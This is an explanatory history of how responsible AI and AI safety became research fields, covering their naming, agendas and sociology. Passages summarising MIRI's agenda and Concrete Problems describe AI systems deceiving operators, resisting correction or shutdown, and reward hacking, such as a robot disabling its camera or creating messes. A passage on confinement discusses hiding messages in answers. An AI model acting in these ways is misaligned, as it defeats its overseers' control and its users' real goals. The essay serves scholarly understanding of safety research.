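# How responsible AI and AI safety became research fields

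## What the two fields study, and what marks the start of a field

Responsible AI and AI safety are research fields that study the harm artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Researchers in responsible AI study how systems in use affect people and institutions, including whom the systems treat unfairly, how open they are to inspection, and who answers for the results. Researchers in AI safety study how systems can fail or escape human control, with consequences ranging from small accidents to a catastrophe for all of humanity. Both fields have older roots, but *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) says they formally took shape in the mid-2010s. The year 2016 is often used as shorthand for that period. Whether a single year can represent it depends on what counts as the start of a field, a question sociologists of science worked on long before anyone asked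 it about AI.

### One system, two sets of questions

Suppose a hospital has more patients who need a specialist treatment than it has places. It buys a model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from past records, to rank the waiting list by need. The records don't include a measure of need, but they do show how many days each patient spent in hospital over the following year, so the developers train the model to predict that instead. The hospital treats the patients with the highest predictions first.

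An AI safety researcher would probably start with the gap between what the hospital wants and what the model computes. Severe illness lengthens a hospital stay, but so does having nobody at home, because the ward cannot discharge a frail patient to an empty flat. Predicting days more accurately may therefore worsen the mismatch by pushing people who live alone and have mild illness further up the list. Researchers call the general problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend "alignment". Bo and colleagues describe alignment, often formulated mathematically, as the initial focus of AI safety.

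The same researcher would also ask about patients unlike any in the records. If the developers used records of adults at a city hospital and the model then ranks children, or people with a new infection, it will still give each of them a number, with no sign that the number is now a guess. Another concern is whether people can stay in control. A doctor who distrusts the ranking can ignore it, but this check might not work for the future systems that much of AI safety is concerned with, which would act on their own and have far wider abilities. Bo and colleagues trace the field's intellectual roots to arguments about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

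Someone from responsible AI would more likely begin with the patients at the bottom of the list. Days in hospital depend on money and distance as well as on illness. A person who cannot miss work, or who lives two hours away, goes home early, and the model treats the short stay as a sign of little need. To measure the effect, the researcher could compare how often the model ranks seriously ill patients too low in each group. The researcher would also ask who is responsible for a wrong ranking: the company that sold the model, the hospital that bought it, or the doctor who followed it. Other questions are whether a patient can learn that a model ranked her and have the result reviewed by somebody with the power to change it, and whether the hospital should use such a model at all. Bo and colleagues write that this community formed around the principles of fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability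 and accountability, with particular weight on the experience of the people whom AI systems affect.

Both sets of questions lead to the choice to predict days in hospital. One researcher sees a badly specified objective and the other sees a source of unfair treatment, and a better measure of need would help with both. Both researchers also need to see how the model arrives at its rankings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found a similar pattern in 3,555 papers from the two fields. The papers overlapped considerably on transparency, reproducibility (whether others can repeat a result) and the weakness of existing governance. They differed in outlook, as responsible AI research has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety research mostly tries to anticipate risks from what AI systems will be able to do. The hospital needs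 both kinds of work, because an appeals office does little about an unnoticed failure on a new infection, and correcting the objective doesn't give patients a way to appeal.

Although the two fields share questions, they have produced little shared writing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. Based on those scores, they put 95.4 per cent of the papers in a category called disengagement. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, which seems to be a stronger claim than the scores can support. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score whatever the reason, and most specialised papers don't mention most other fields.

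### Names that overlap

"Responsible AI" and "AI ethics" often refer to the same people. A researcher who measured the hospital model's unequal errors might publish at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) or the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take these two conferences to represent AI ethics, but people who speak of responsible AI usually have fairness, accountability and transparency in mind too. The terms differ mostly in emphasis. "Ethics" emphasises the moral question, and "responsible" emphasises the conduct of the organisation that builds or buys the system. The same researcher may use either label, depending on the audience.

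Some authors use "responsible AI" more widely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it as an umbrella term for all technical and social efforts to have AI developed and used safely, ethically and for the benefit of society, so it includes AI safety. This usage makes sense because a hospital would hardly be acting responsibly if it installed a fair and open model that failed the first time it encountered a new infection. Bo and colleagues avoid choosing between the wider and narrower meanings by grouping both fields with related ones as "AI Safety & Ethics".

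Using the umbrella sense in a history would leave one field with one beginning, and so hide the question of whether two communities arose together or separately. The narrower sense, which keeps that question open, defines responsible AI as research and practice on the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI. Later studies mostly call the people who do this work the AI ethics community. AI safety is research on preventing accidents, loss of control and other severe harm from AI systems. Researchers disagree about how wide that definition should be, and some would count the unfair ranking itself as a safety failure.

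### What makes a topic a field

Many people can work on the same topic without forming a field. Ten statisticians at ten hospitals might each notice that a ranking model misjudges patients who go home early, publish in different medical journals and never hear of one another.

They might lack an agreed way of settling whether a claim is true. In *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina (1999) compared laboratories in high energy physics and molecular biology to see how each discipline arrives at what it accepts as knowledge. As Kruse and Silvast report in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, she defined epistemic cultures as "cultures that create and warrant knowledge". She was interested in the "machineries" behind the findings, meaning a discipline's instruments, methods and empirical approaches, and in how scientists build them. Different machineries produce different knowledge, even where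 the object looks the same. In the hospital, one group might accept a claim about the model only after a test on thousands of simulated patients, and another only after interviews with people the hospital turned away.

Bo and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical background tended to value research with human subjects less, and they collaborated less across disciplines. The survey deliberately sorted people by type of work (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative), so the result shows a split between methods and only suggests one between the two fields. Epistemic cultures are also hard to date because, as Kruse and Silvast stress, they change constantly and sometimes merge. A historian can therefore say that two communities now judge evidence differently without being able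 to name the year this began.

People also argue over a field's boundaries. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, coined the term boundary-work for scientists' habit of ascribing selected characteristics to science to set it apart from something else. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science, called science empirical and useful when his rival was religion, and theoretical and pure when his rival was engineering. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists excluded the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps of the skull, and this kept them out of posts and meetings. George Combe, their chief advocate, failed to get the university's chair of logic and could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

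Gieryn expected boundary-work wherever a profession wants to expand into a rival's territory, exclude competitors from within, or protect its autonomy by placing blame elsewhere. He added that it would "no doubt" also serve to separate specialties within science, but his three cases all concern the line between science and something outside it, so applying his account to specialties is an assumption, though a reasonable one. On that assumption, a definition of AI safety or responsible AI written by a member of either field describes the work and may also be an attempt to settle who belongs. Such an attempt need not be cynical. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science really is both empirical and theoretical.

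The account that comes closest to explaining how a field starts is that of Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. They treat new disciplines and subfields as something like social movements. In the definition quoted in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on a social science blog, such movements are "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" against resistance from other scholars. Their four propositions concern the conditions under which a movement is likely to appear and succeed:

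- People of high standing are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their discipline.
- The movement can get at resources such as funding, jobs and prestige.
- It has places where members can spend time with possible recruits.
- Members present their ideas in a way that speaks to the concerns of those already in the discipline.

*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls the propositions a starting point drawn from case studies. Understanding Society goes further and objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for generalisations that seldom show how particular institutions brought a change about. That complaint is fair, so in a history of AI research the propositions can indicate where to look for evidence that money or meetings created a field, but they cannot prove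 it.

### Six markers

These sociologists' work suggests six signs of a new field that can be dated: a name, a shared list of problems, regular meetings, dedicated money and posts, a measurable output, and people who recognise one another as members. None of the sociologists drew up a checklist for dating a field. The signs may appear in different years, and their order may vary from field to field.

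A name is the easiest sign of a new field to look up, since one can search for its first use in print. It also helps people say what belongs to the field. But people often work on a subject before it has a name. Bo and colleagues trace AI safety and AI ethics back to the ethics of technology, social studies of science, and safety engineering, which studies accidents in industrial plants and other complex systems. A search for either modern name would miss almost all of that earlier work. It can also turn up a phrase that one author used once, in another sense, and nobody adopted.

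The shared list of problems corresponds to what Frickel and Gross, as quoted by Muehlhauser, call a "more or less coherent program" towards which the core members consciously direct their work. It is often published as a research agenda, which lists open problems and invites others to work on them. An agenda has an exact publication date, but that date may be a misleading marker of when the field began, because an agenda at first reflects only the views of the people who wrote it, and it takes years to see whether others adopted it. Where researchers simply copy one another's problems, no document shows when the list became shared.

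Meetings matter in the theory because recruiting happens there; Understanding Society mentions laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments. Conferences are attractive evidence because they have a first date and a list of speakers, but relying on them favours communities that organise in the usual academic way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could take AI ethics papers from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, but they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. Much of the newest AI safety work comes out as preprints (papers posted before peer review) and blog posts, so the field would look younger or smaller than it is if judged by conferences alone.

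Grants and job titles show that someone other than the enthusiasts was willing to pay. They don't account for the researcher who works on the hospital model in the evenings, or on a salary meant for medical statistics. They can also come before the research, because a donor can announce a programme before anyone is qualified to fill it. Frickel told Muehlhauser that his own theory, which he called a product still under development, might one day serve as something like a recipe for building a movement of experts. To the extent that organisers follow such a recipe, early money and meetings are evidence that they intended to create a field, and one has to check separately whether researchers joined it.

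Output seems the most objective of the six, and Frickel hoped that data on journal publications would help to identify movements across many disciplines. But the count depends on how the papers are collected. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers for AI ethics and 1,780 for AI safety. These totals don't measure the fields' relative size, because the first set is everything from two conferences and the second extends an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Counts also leave out people who do not publish, such as some of those who work on policy. And they rise when AI research as a whole grows, so an increase may not be specific to the field.

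Mutual recognition is the marker that the ten isolated statisticians most obviously lack. According to Understanding Society, Frickel and Gross treat intellectual identity, a scholar's sense of what kind of thinker they are, as central to how a movement wins people over. Evidence of mutual recognition comes from interviews, memoirs and surveys, where hindsight may affect when people say they began to feel they belonged. The evidence also depends on who is asked. Bo and colleagues let anyone who identified as working on relevant research take part, to include independent researchers and those who feel left out by narrow definitions of AI safety. This approach still misses researchers who do the same work but reject the label, and it cannot show whether others in the field would accept those who say they belong.

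## When the two names appeared in print

"AI safety" was in the title of a prominent machine learning paper in June 2016, but the term had appeared in print at least three years earlier. One history dates the label "responsible AI" to 2017. Both names had forerunners, so these close dates don't show that the two fields got their names together.

### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

Around 2000, some people who worried about machines far cleverer than humans used the term "friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He was writing for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he thought such systems might pass the human level very quickly and keep improving.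 He used "friendly" to describe how the machine behaved, and did not mean that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship.

That document came out on 15 June 2001, but the term is older. The version history at the back lists a section called "Friendly AI" that went online on 16 January. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, a message of 18 April, Yudkowsky (2001) reminded readers that "back in September" he had put a longer paper aside to write "a small subpaper" of that name. If he remembered his wording correctly, the term goes back at least to September 2000.

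It is harder to tell who else used the term "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky circulated the draft among transhumanists, people who want to extend human abilities through technology. In May 2001 the website KurzweilAI.net published *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that referred readers to the institute's site. Years later, in a text that cites Yudkowsky's work of 2008, the Singularity Institute still introduced the idea as "what we call 'Friendly AI'". Organisations usually use such wording for their own terms.

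The word "safety" had a different emphasis, on engineering. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) proposed "a new field we will term 'AI Safety Engineering.'" The book containing the paper is from 2013, but the paper cites conferences as late as December 2011, so the wording may be a year or two older. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, chose the name in opposition to "machine ethics", and his subtitle is "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". He begins with ten labels then in use for work on machines and ethics, including roboethics, cyborg ethics and "ethicALife". He complained that most of this work was philosophers arguing over which moral code to build into a machine, and that no code could satisfy everyone because people disagree about ethics. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding". He later told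 MIRI, in an interview about the difference, that machine ethics set out to construct an artificial ethicist.

Yampolskiy's examples of safety engineering included methods for confining a superintelligent system so that people could use its answers without letting it out. One method was to ask only "safe questions", which a person could answer unaided, given time. For example, a scientist might have two equally promising cancer treatments that each take three years to test, and ask the system which to test first. The answer is a single bit, so the system has hardly any room to hide a message in it. The worst it can do is send her to the wrong treatment first, which might have happened anyway. Yampolskiy's grand challenge for the new field was to develop safety mechanisms that would still work after a system had redesigned itself thousands of times.

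All this looks like boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, as Yampolskiy wanted practising computer scientists to take over a subject he thought philosophers had kept to themselves. It is weaker evidence that he coined the phrase "AI safety". In the paragraph that names the new field, he adds that concrete work in it "has already begun", with references going back to 1998, and then mentions "AI safety research" without explaining it, as though readers would know what it was. He also had ties to the people who spoke of friendly AI. He and Fox, who was at the Singularity Institute, repeated the call for a new science of safety engineering in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. In the abstract they ask for systems with "human-friendly values", using some of the older vocabulary alongside the new.

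"Alignment" entered print through *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), a short essay published on 14 November 2014 on Edge, a website where scientists write for a general audience. Russell was a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook. The essay concerns the utility function, the formula a system uses to score possible outcomes. A human designer presumably writes this formula, and it may not match what people value, which is very difficult to pin down. Russell called this the value alignment problem. In another Edge text, he proposed changing the goal of AI research from "pure intelligence" to intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

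The problem predated Russell's essay. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford told its readers that the essay described FHI's own position, and a commenter in the forum thread *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* pointed out that Russell's 2009 textbook already mentioned Yudkowsky by name. The essay added a phrase with no overtones of friendship, from an author most AI students had read.

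No single name had won by 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, put neither "safety" nor "alignment" in their title. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on accidents in machine learning systems. That September Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, a page on the website of the Future of Life Institute, listed Russell's project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning" under the heading "AI Safety Research". In October Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, dropped "engineering" from the name and counted failures of existing, narrow AI systems as safety failures too. (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.)

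The blog post *Alignment and safety part one* describes the wider meaning as deliberate. Its writer is a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute and has long belonged to the community concerned with existential risk. According to the post, the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concerns respectable by including problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and some members later promoted "AI existential safety" to undo the dilution. The dates fit the titles of 2015 and 2016. The motive is harder to check, since titles don't show why anyone chose them, and the post offers it only as the writer's view.

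Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe almost the opposite shift. They start from safety science, the engineering discipline in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has since stretched to cover systemic injustice and existential risk, as well as milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. They treat existential risk as an addition, but texts that use the compound "AI safety" included it early on. In 2013, Yampolskiy's example of AI safety research was the confinement of a superintelligence, and narrow systems got more attention later. The two histories are compatible if one distinguishes the word "safety" from the name "AI safety". Engineers had long used the word in their own sense, and the people who attached it to AI brought different worries.

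### "Responsible AI" and the year 2017

The most specific date for the name "responsible AI" comes from *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history written for a British research programme on the subject. Tollon and Vallor write that the label emerged in 2017 as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for research by AI companies and large consulting firms, which wanted their products to meet social expectations of fairness, transparency, accountability, safety and privacy. They add that Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, PwC and Accenture have all produced internal documents on responsible AI since that year.

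A consultancy may well have used the label "responsible AI" in 2017, but the dated texts that Tollon and Vallor cite support 2018 or 2019 better. Among the company texts, Google's *AI Principles* are from 2018 and Microsoft's are from 2019, the year Meta set up its responsible AI team. Tollon and Vallor's example from 2017 is a research unit that DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, named "Ethics & Society", not "responsible AI". The earliest works they cite to show how scholars have applied the idea of responsibility to AI, including Dignum's, are from 2019.

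Their claim also has two parts, which need different evidence. A single text from before 2017 that used "responsible AI" as a name would refute the first part, that the label emerged in that year. It would not refute the second part, that companies made the label common. Testing that would require comparing how often companies and everyone else used the label each year. An earlier use would not be surprising, because "responsible" was already a familiar adjective in science policy and could easily be applied to AI.

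In *Two tribes or more?*, Randles, Tancoigne and Joly (2022) reconstructed that older history from publications and interviews with nine former European Commission officials. They found that "responsible innovation" took off in the late 1990s, in response to a series of crises. In 2011 the Commission's research directorate took up the longer phrase "responsible research and innovation" and made it a theme meant to run through all of Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that began in 2014. The phrase was partly a new name under which officials regrouped activities they had previously funded as "science in society". Randles and colleagues describe a rapid rise and a sharp demise within a few years.

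The policy applied to all research, not just AI, but Tollon and Vallor think it influenced how people use the word "responsible". In this tradition, calling a technology responsible means that it is socially benign, without specifying who answers for its results. *Unravelling Responsible AI*, by Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, goes a little further and treats responsible AI as the specific application of the European framework to AI. The ideas are similar, but to show that the companies got the word from EU policymakers, a historian would need to find people or documents that passed it on.

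Tollon and Vallor have a different explanation for the companies' choice. Companies could have used "ethical", since academics already had a large literature on AI ethics. Tollon and Vallor suggest that "responsible" was more comfortable because it sounds good without further definition, whereas "ethical" invites open questions about justice or how to live. "Responsible" can also suggest that it is enough to follow the right process, with checklists, impact assessments and fairness tests that technical staff can run themselves. They offer this only as a possible reason and do not quote anyone who made the choice. It would explain why the label suited companies, but it might have suited them equally well if they had picked it up by accident.

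The research community came before the companies, although someone who searched only for the label "responsible AI" might conclude that the companies had started the research. In 2014, researchers began meeting at a workshop named after fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, and the conference that grew out of it, FAccT, kept those three words. Microsoft's principles for responsible AI list all three, together with reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Tollon and Vallor now describe FAccT as the premier venue for research in responsible AI.

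### Later uses, and two institutes that dropped "safety"

By the 2020s "responsible AI" had spread well beyond the companies, though often without a settled meaning. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues conducted an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews). They searched four databases for reviews published between 2013 and May 2024 that dealt with both AI and responsibility, found 555 papers after removing duplicates, and kept twelve. All twelve were published in 2021 or later, nine of them in 2023 and 2024. Their subjects include dentistry, auditing, social media, national AI strategies and the teaching of young children.

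Five of the twelve reviews assume that readers know what responsible AI is and do not define it. Others treat it as a synonym, a variation or a component of "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI", or use it as an umbrella term for other principles. These results show how loosely authors use the term, but they are poor evidence of when it became common, because reviews appear years after the work they cover. A paper could also qualify by mentioning "responsible" or "responsibility" in connection with AI. Only three of the twelve have "responsible AI" in the title, and some of the others may count as responsible AI reviews more because Reyes-Cruz and colleagues classified them that way than because their own authors did.

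Meanwhile, two of the most visible users of the term "AI safety" dropped it in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Tollon and Vallor report that the institute's mission also narrowed and no longer included unfair bias or the protection of free speech. In June the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Alignment and safety part one* attributes some of the rebranding as "security" to the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry, which had come to treat "AI safety" as a partisan cause, partly because early safety work on language models had paid much attention to racial and gender bias. This is again one insider's reading, but it agrees with Tollon and Vallor that by 2025 "safety" had come to include matters that the fairness researchers had long regarded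 as theirs.

Others have wanted to replace the name "AI safety" for a reason unrelated to governments. *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI* argues for "responsible AI" on the ground that AI is a general-purpose technology, neither safe nor unsafe until somebody applies it. The article concedes that an aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled pilot, because of how its makers built it, but treats AI differently. This distinction is doubtful for many actual systems. A hospital model that confidently ranks patients unlike any in its records would mislead even a careful doctor, and the fault would lie in the model.

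### What a first use proves

People argue over who coined even recent phrases. In 2023 Jack Stilgoe, who had co-written a standard definition of responsible innovation ten years earlier, complained that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the British government had let the industry set its agenda. Making Science Public (2023), a blog, reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, asked Stilgoe for a source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in a 2023 paper, most of whose authors did not work at OpenAI, and he understood that the phrase had been in use before then. Stilgoe's main complaint was about whose concerns the government had adopted, which the origin of the phrase could not settle.

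A dated text proves only that a phrase existed by that date. An older text can always turn up, as Yudkowsky's own messages did for "friendly AI". Finding the phrase in later texts doesn't prove that people had adopted the idea. When Randles and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2014 for the exact words "responsible research and innovation", they got 548 results. Only 107 had the phrase in the title, abstract or keywords, and most of the rest appeared because a publisher's website displayed them next to an article on the subject. Of the 97 documents they could obtain in full, 27 discussed the idea at any length.

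A name also doesn't show that a field existed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines a field as any "recognizably cohesive community of researchers" inquiring into a subject, and by that standard a name can appear before or after the field does. Yampolskiy had a name for his subject in 2013, but he ended his paper by asking readers to start the journals and conferences that AI safety research still lacked. Fairness researchers were holding workshops in 2014, before companies had given their subject the name "responsible AI", which is now often used for it.

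## The papers that defined each field's problems

Between December 2014 and June 2016, three groups of writers published lists of AI safety problems that newcomers could choose from. Fairness research has no obvious counterpart to those lists. Its problems grew out of a mathematical definition from 2011 and a dispute over a news investigation published in May 2016, so it is harder to say when researchers began to share them.

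### MIRI's mathematics and the priorities of January 2015

MIRI's mathematical agenda came first. MIRI announced it on 23 December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014) and later retitled it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). The paper starts from the premise that more resources help with nearly any goal. A system much more capable than people would therefore have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to deceive its operators or resist repair. To prevent this, designers would need to build a system that reliably pursues whatever goal they give it, state a beneficial goal precisely, and keep the system cooperative while they correct their mistakes.

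Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that few people were studying and on which researchers could make progress immediately. The work also had to help with aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general, and be something people could not safely leave to an AI system. They left out program verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, because many people already studied it, although they thought it crucial for very reliable programs. Choosing problems partly because few others studied them was likely to make the agenda look strange to most other researchers.

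Soares and Fallenstein's agenda includes decision theory, the study of what makes a choice the best one available. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, neither player can affect the other, so the program should treat the copy's move as fixed and defect. But the copy runs the same code and will make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that accounts for this logical link and determines how far it extends, for example to an opponent that makes the same move only 98 per cent of the time.

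The agenda also covers logical uncertainty. A person may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still be unable to work out where a ball dropped into it will come out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that anyone who knows how the machine works also knows everything that follows from it. Soares and Fallenstein also want systems to be "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction. The shutdown problem is to find preferences that make a system switch itself off when somebody presses a button, but give it no reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. They doubt that a simple penalty for deception would help, since a capable system could keep resisting in ways that don't meet the technical definition of deception.

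Soares and Fallenstein defend this theoretical work with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer could complete that search, but it gave programmers a clear idea of what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. A reader in the forum thread *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that a useful theory of safety could come before the capability it was about, and thought the two would have to develop together. The chess analogy probably doesn't answer his objection, because Shannon knew the rules of chess and nobody has an equivalent set of rules for the world.

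The research priorities that accompanied the open letter of January 2015 are much broader. Russell and colleagues divide them into a short-term and a long-term half. The short-term half begins with economics, including the possibility that automation will widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender. It goes on to law and ethics, with questions about liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Only then does it reach computer science, where it lists four ways to make systems robust:

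- Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties.
- Validity means making sure that a system with those properties doesn't also behave in unwanted ways.
- Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

The difference between verification and validity mattered most for later work. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even with a correct proof, the system can do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container onto the floor, it will fully meet this requirement by cleaning up the same dirt over and over. A proof cannot reveal this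 kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

The long-term half applies the same four headings to systems that might match or surpass people at most mental tasks, and it takes up several of MIRI's topics, including corrigibility and decision theory. Russell and colleagues justify the effort by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. In January 2015, a single document thus covered topics that two communities later divided between them. A later agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), notes that MIRI's topics do not directly address AI systems that serve several parties with different interests, whereas the section on law and ethics in the 2015 priorities can be read as doing so. Because the 2015 document covered so much, it identified important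 subjects for machine learning researchers but suggested few experiments.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei, Olah and colleagues supplied experiments in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They thought that the public debate had dwelt on extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that bringing these into discussions of accidents was unnecessary and often led to imprecise speculation.

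"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may be able to judge the results correctly but lack the resources to do it often. In other cases the objective is right and the trouble comes from the learning process. The paper illustrates these causes with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot learns mainly by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more.

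**Side effects of a wrong objective.** Suppose the robot has to carry a box across the room, and a vase stands on the shortest route. Going straight ahead breaks the vase and earns a reward of 10. A detour takes longer and earns 9. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot breaks it. If the designer subtracts 2 for a broken vase, the direct route earns 8 and the robot takes the detour. Any penalty above 1 would work, because the detour lowers the reward by only 1.

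The penalty works for a vase that the designer thought of in advance. An office also has electrical sockets, walls and many other things the robot could damage, and nobody can list them all. Amodei and colleagues therefore look for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version measures how far the room is from its initial state, but a robot with this penalty would also resist changes made by other people. If someone moved a chair, the robot might put it back. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. This can fail when the robot is carrying something heavy, because stopping suddenly may be dangerous. Both versions also depend on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as a constant feature or as something that changes all the time.

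"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising influence, so that a robot doesn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to spill it. "Empowerment" is an existing measure of how precisely an agent's actions could determine what happens next, but it is a poor measure of harm. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it. A robot penalised for empowerment might even destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

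**Reward hacking.** When the objective is wrong, the robot may find an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the reward. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes, much like Russell's vacuum cleaner. If a designer notices that a good day's cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues link this to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target.

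The problem had already occurred in practice. Bird and Layzell reported in 2002 that an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillating circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Both MIRI's agenda and *Concrete Problems* cite this case. Amodei and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a cap on the total reward, several different rewards at once, and "trip wires", which are deliberate weaknesses that set off an alarm if the robot exploits them. They note that a cap does nothing about a robot that closes its eyes, and that a sufficiently capable system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it.

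**Scalable oversight.** Some objectives take too long to check frequently. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people in the office wouldn't have time to answer questions about every object. The best measure of its work might be how satisfied a user would be after a few hours of close inspection. During training, designers have to rely on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

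To study this, Amodei and colleagues propose letting an agent see its reward on only a small share of its attempts, while all of them count towards its performance. The agent then has to learn which easily observed signals predict the real reward, and when to trust them. In the first experiment they describe, an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart and sees its reward in a random 10 per cent of episodes. The experiment would test whether it learns nearly as fast as an agent that always sees the reward. They would then move to Atari games, where the agent could learn to read the score from the screen.

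**Safe exploration during learning.** To learn, the robot must try actions whose results it doesn't know. It should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into a socket. Common exploration methods choose actions at random or assume that unfamiliar ones will turn out well, so they do nothing to avoid the socket. Engineers who train robot helicopters often add a fixed rule that takes over when the machine gets too close to the ground. Such rules are enough when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which would hardly be true of a system that ran a power grid. One alternative is to let a system explore freely only where it can recover from any mistake, as a small drone can when it is high in the air. Amodei and colleagues thought safe exploration was probably the most studied of the five problems.

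**Distributional shift** is a problem with the learning process. A system learns from one distribution of cases, p₀, and then meets another, p\*. A cleaning robot that learned harsh methods on a factory floor could do damage in an office, and if it has never seen a pet, it might try to wash one with soap. The hospital model that ranks children after learning from adult records has the same defect. Amodei and colleagues want a system to perform well on p\* in many cases and to recognise the cases in which it doesn't. Speech recognition systems at the time that were trained on clear recordings made many mistakes on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong answers.

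A standard remedy is to weight each training case by p\*(x)/p₀(x), where x is the input, so that cases resembling the new ones count more. This assumes that the same input calls for the same answer in both settings. In the hospital, it would mean that a child and an adult with identical records need the same care. Nobody can test this assumption without correct answers from the new setting, and if it is false, the system may fail without any sign. The weights also become enormous when the old and new cases hardly overlap.

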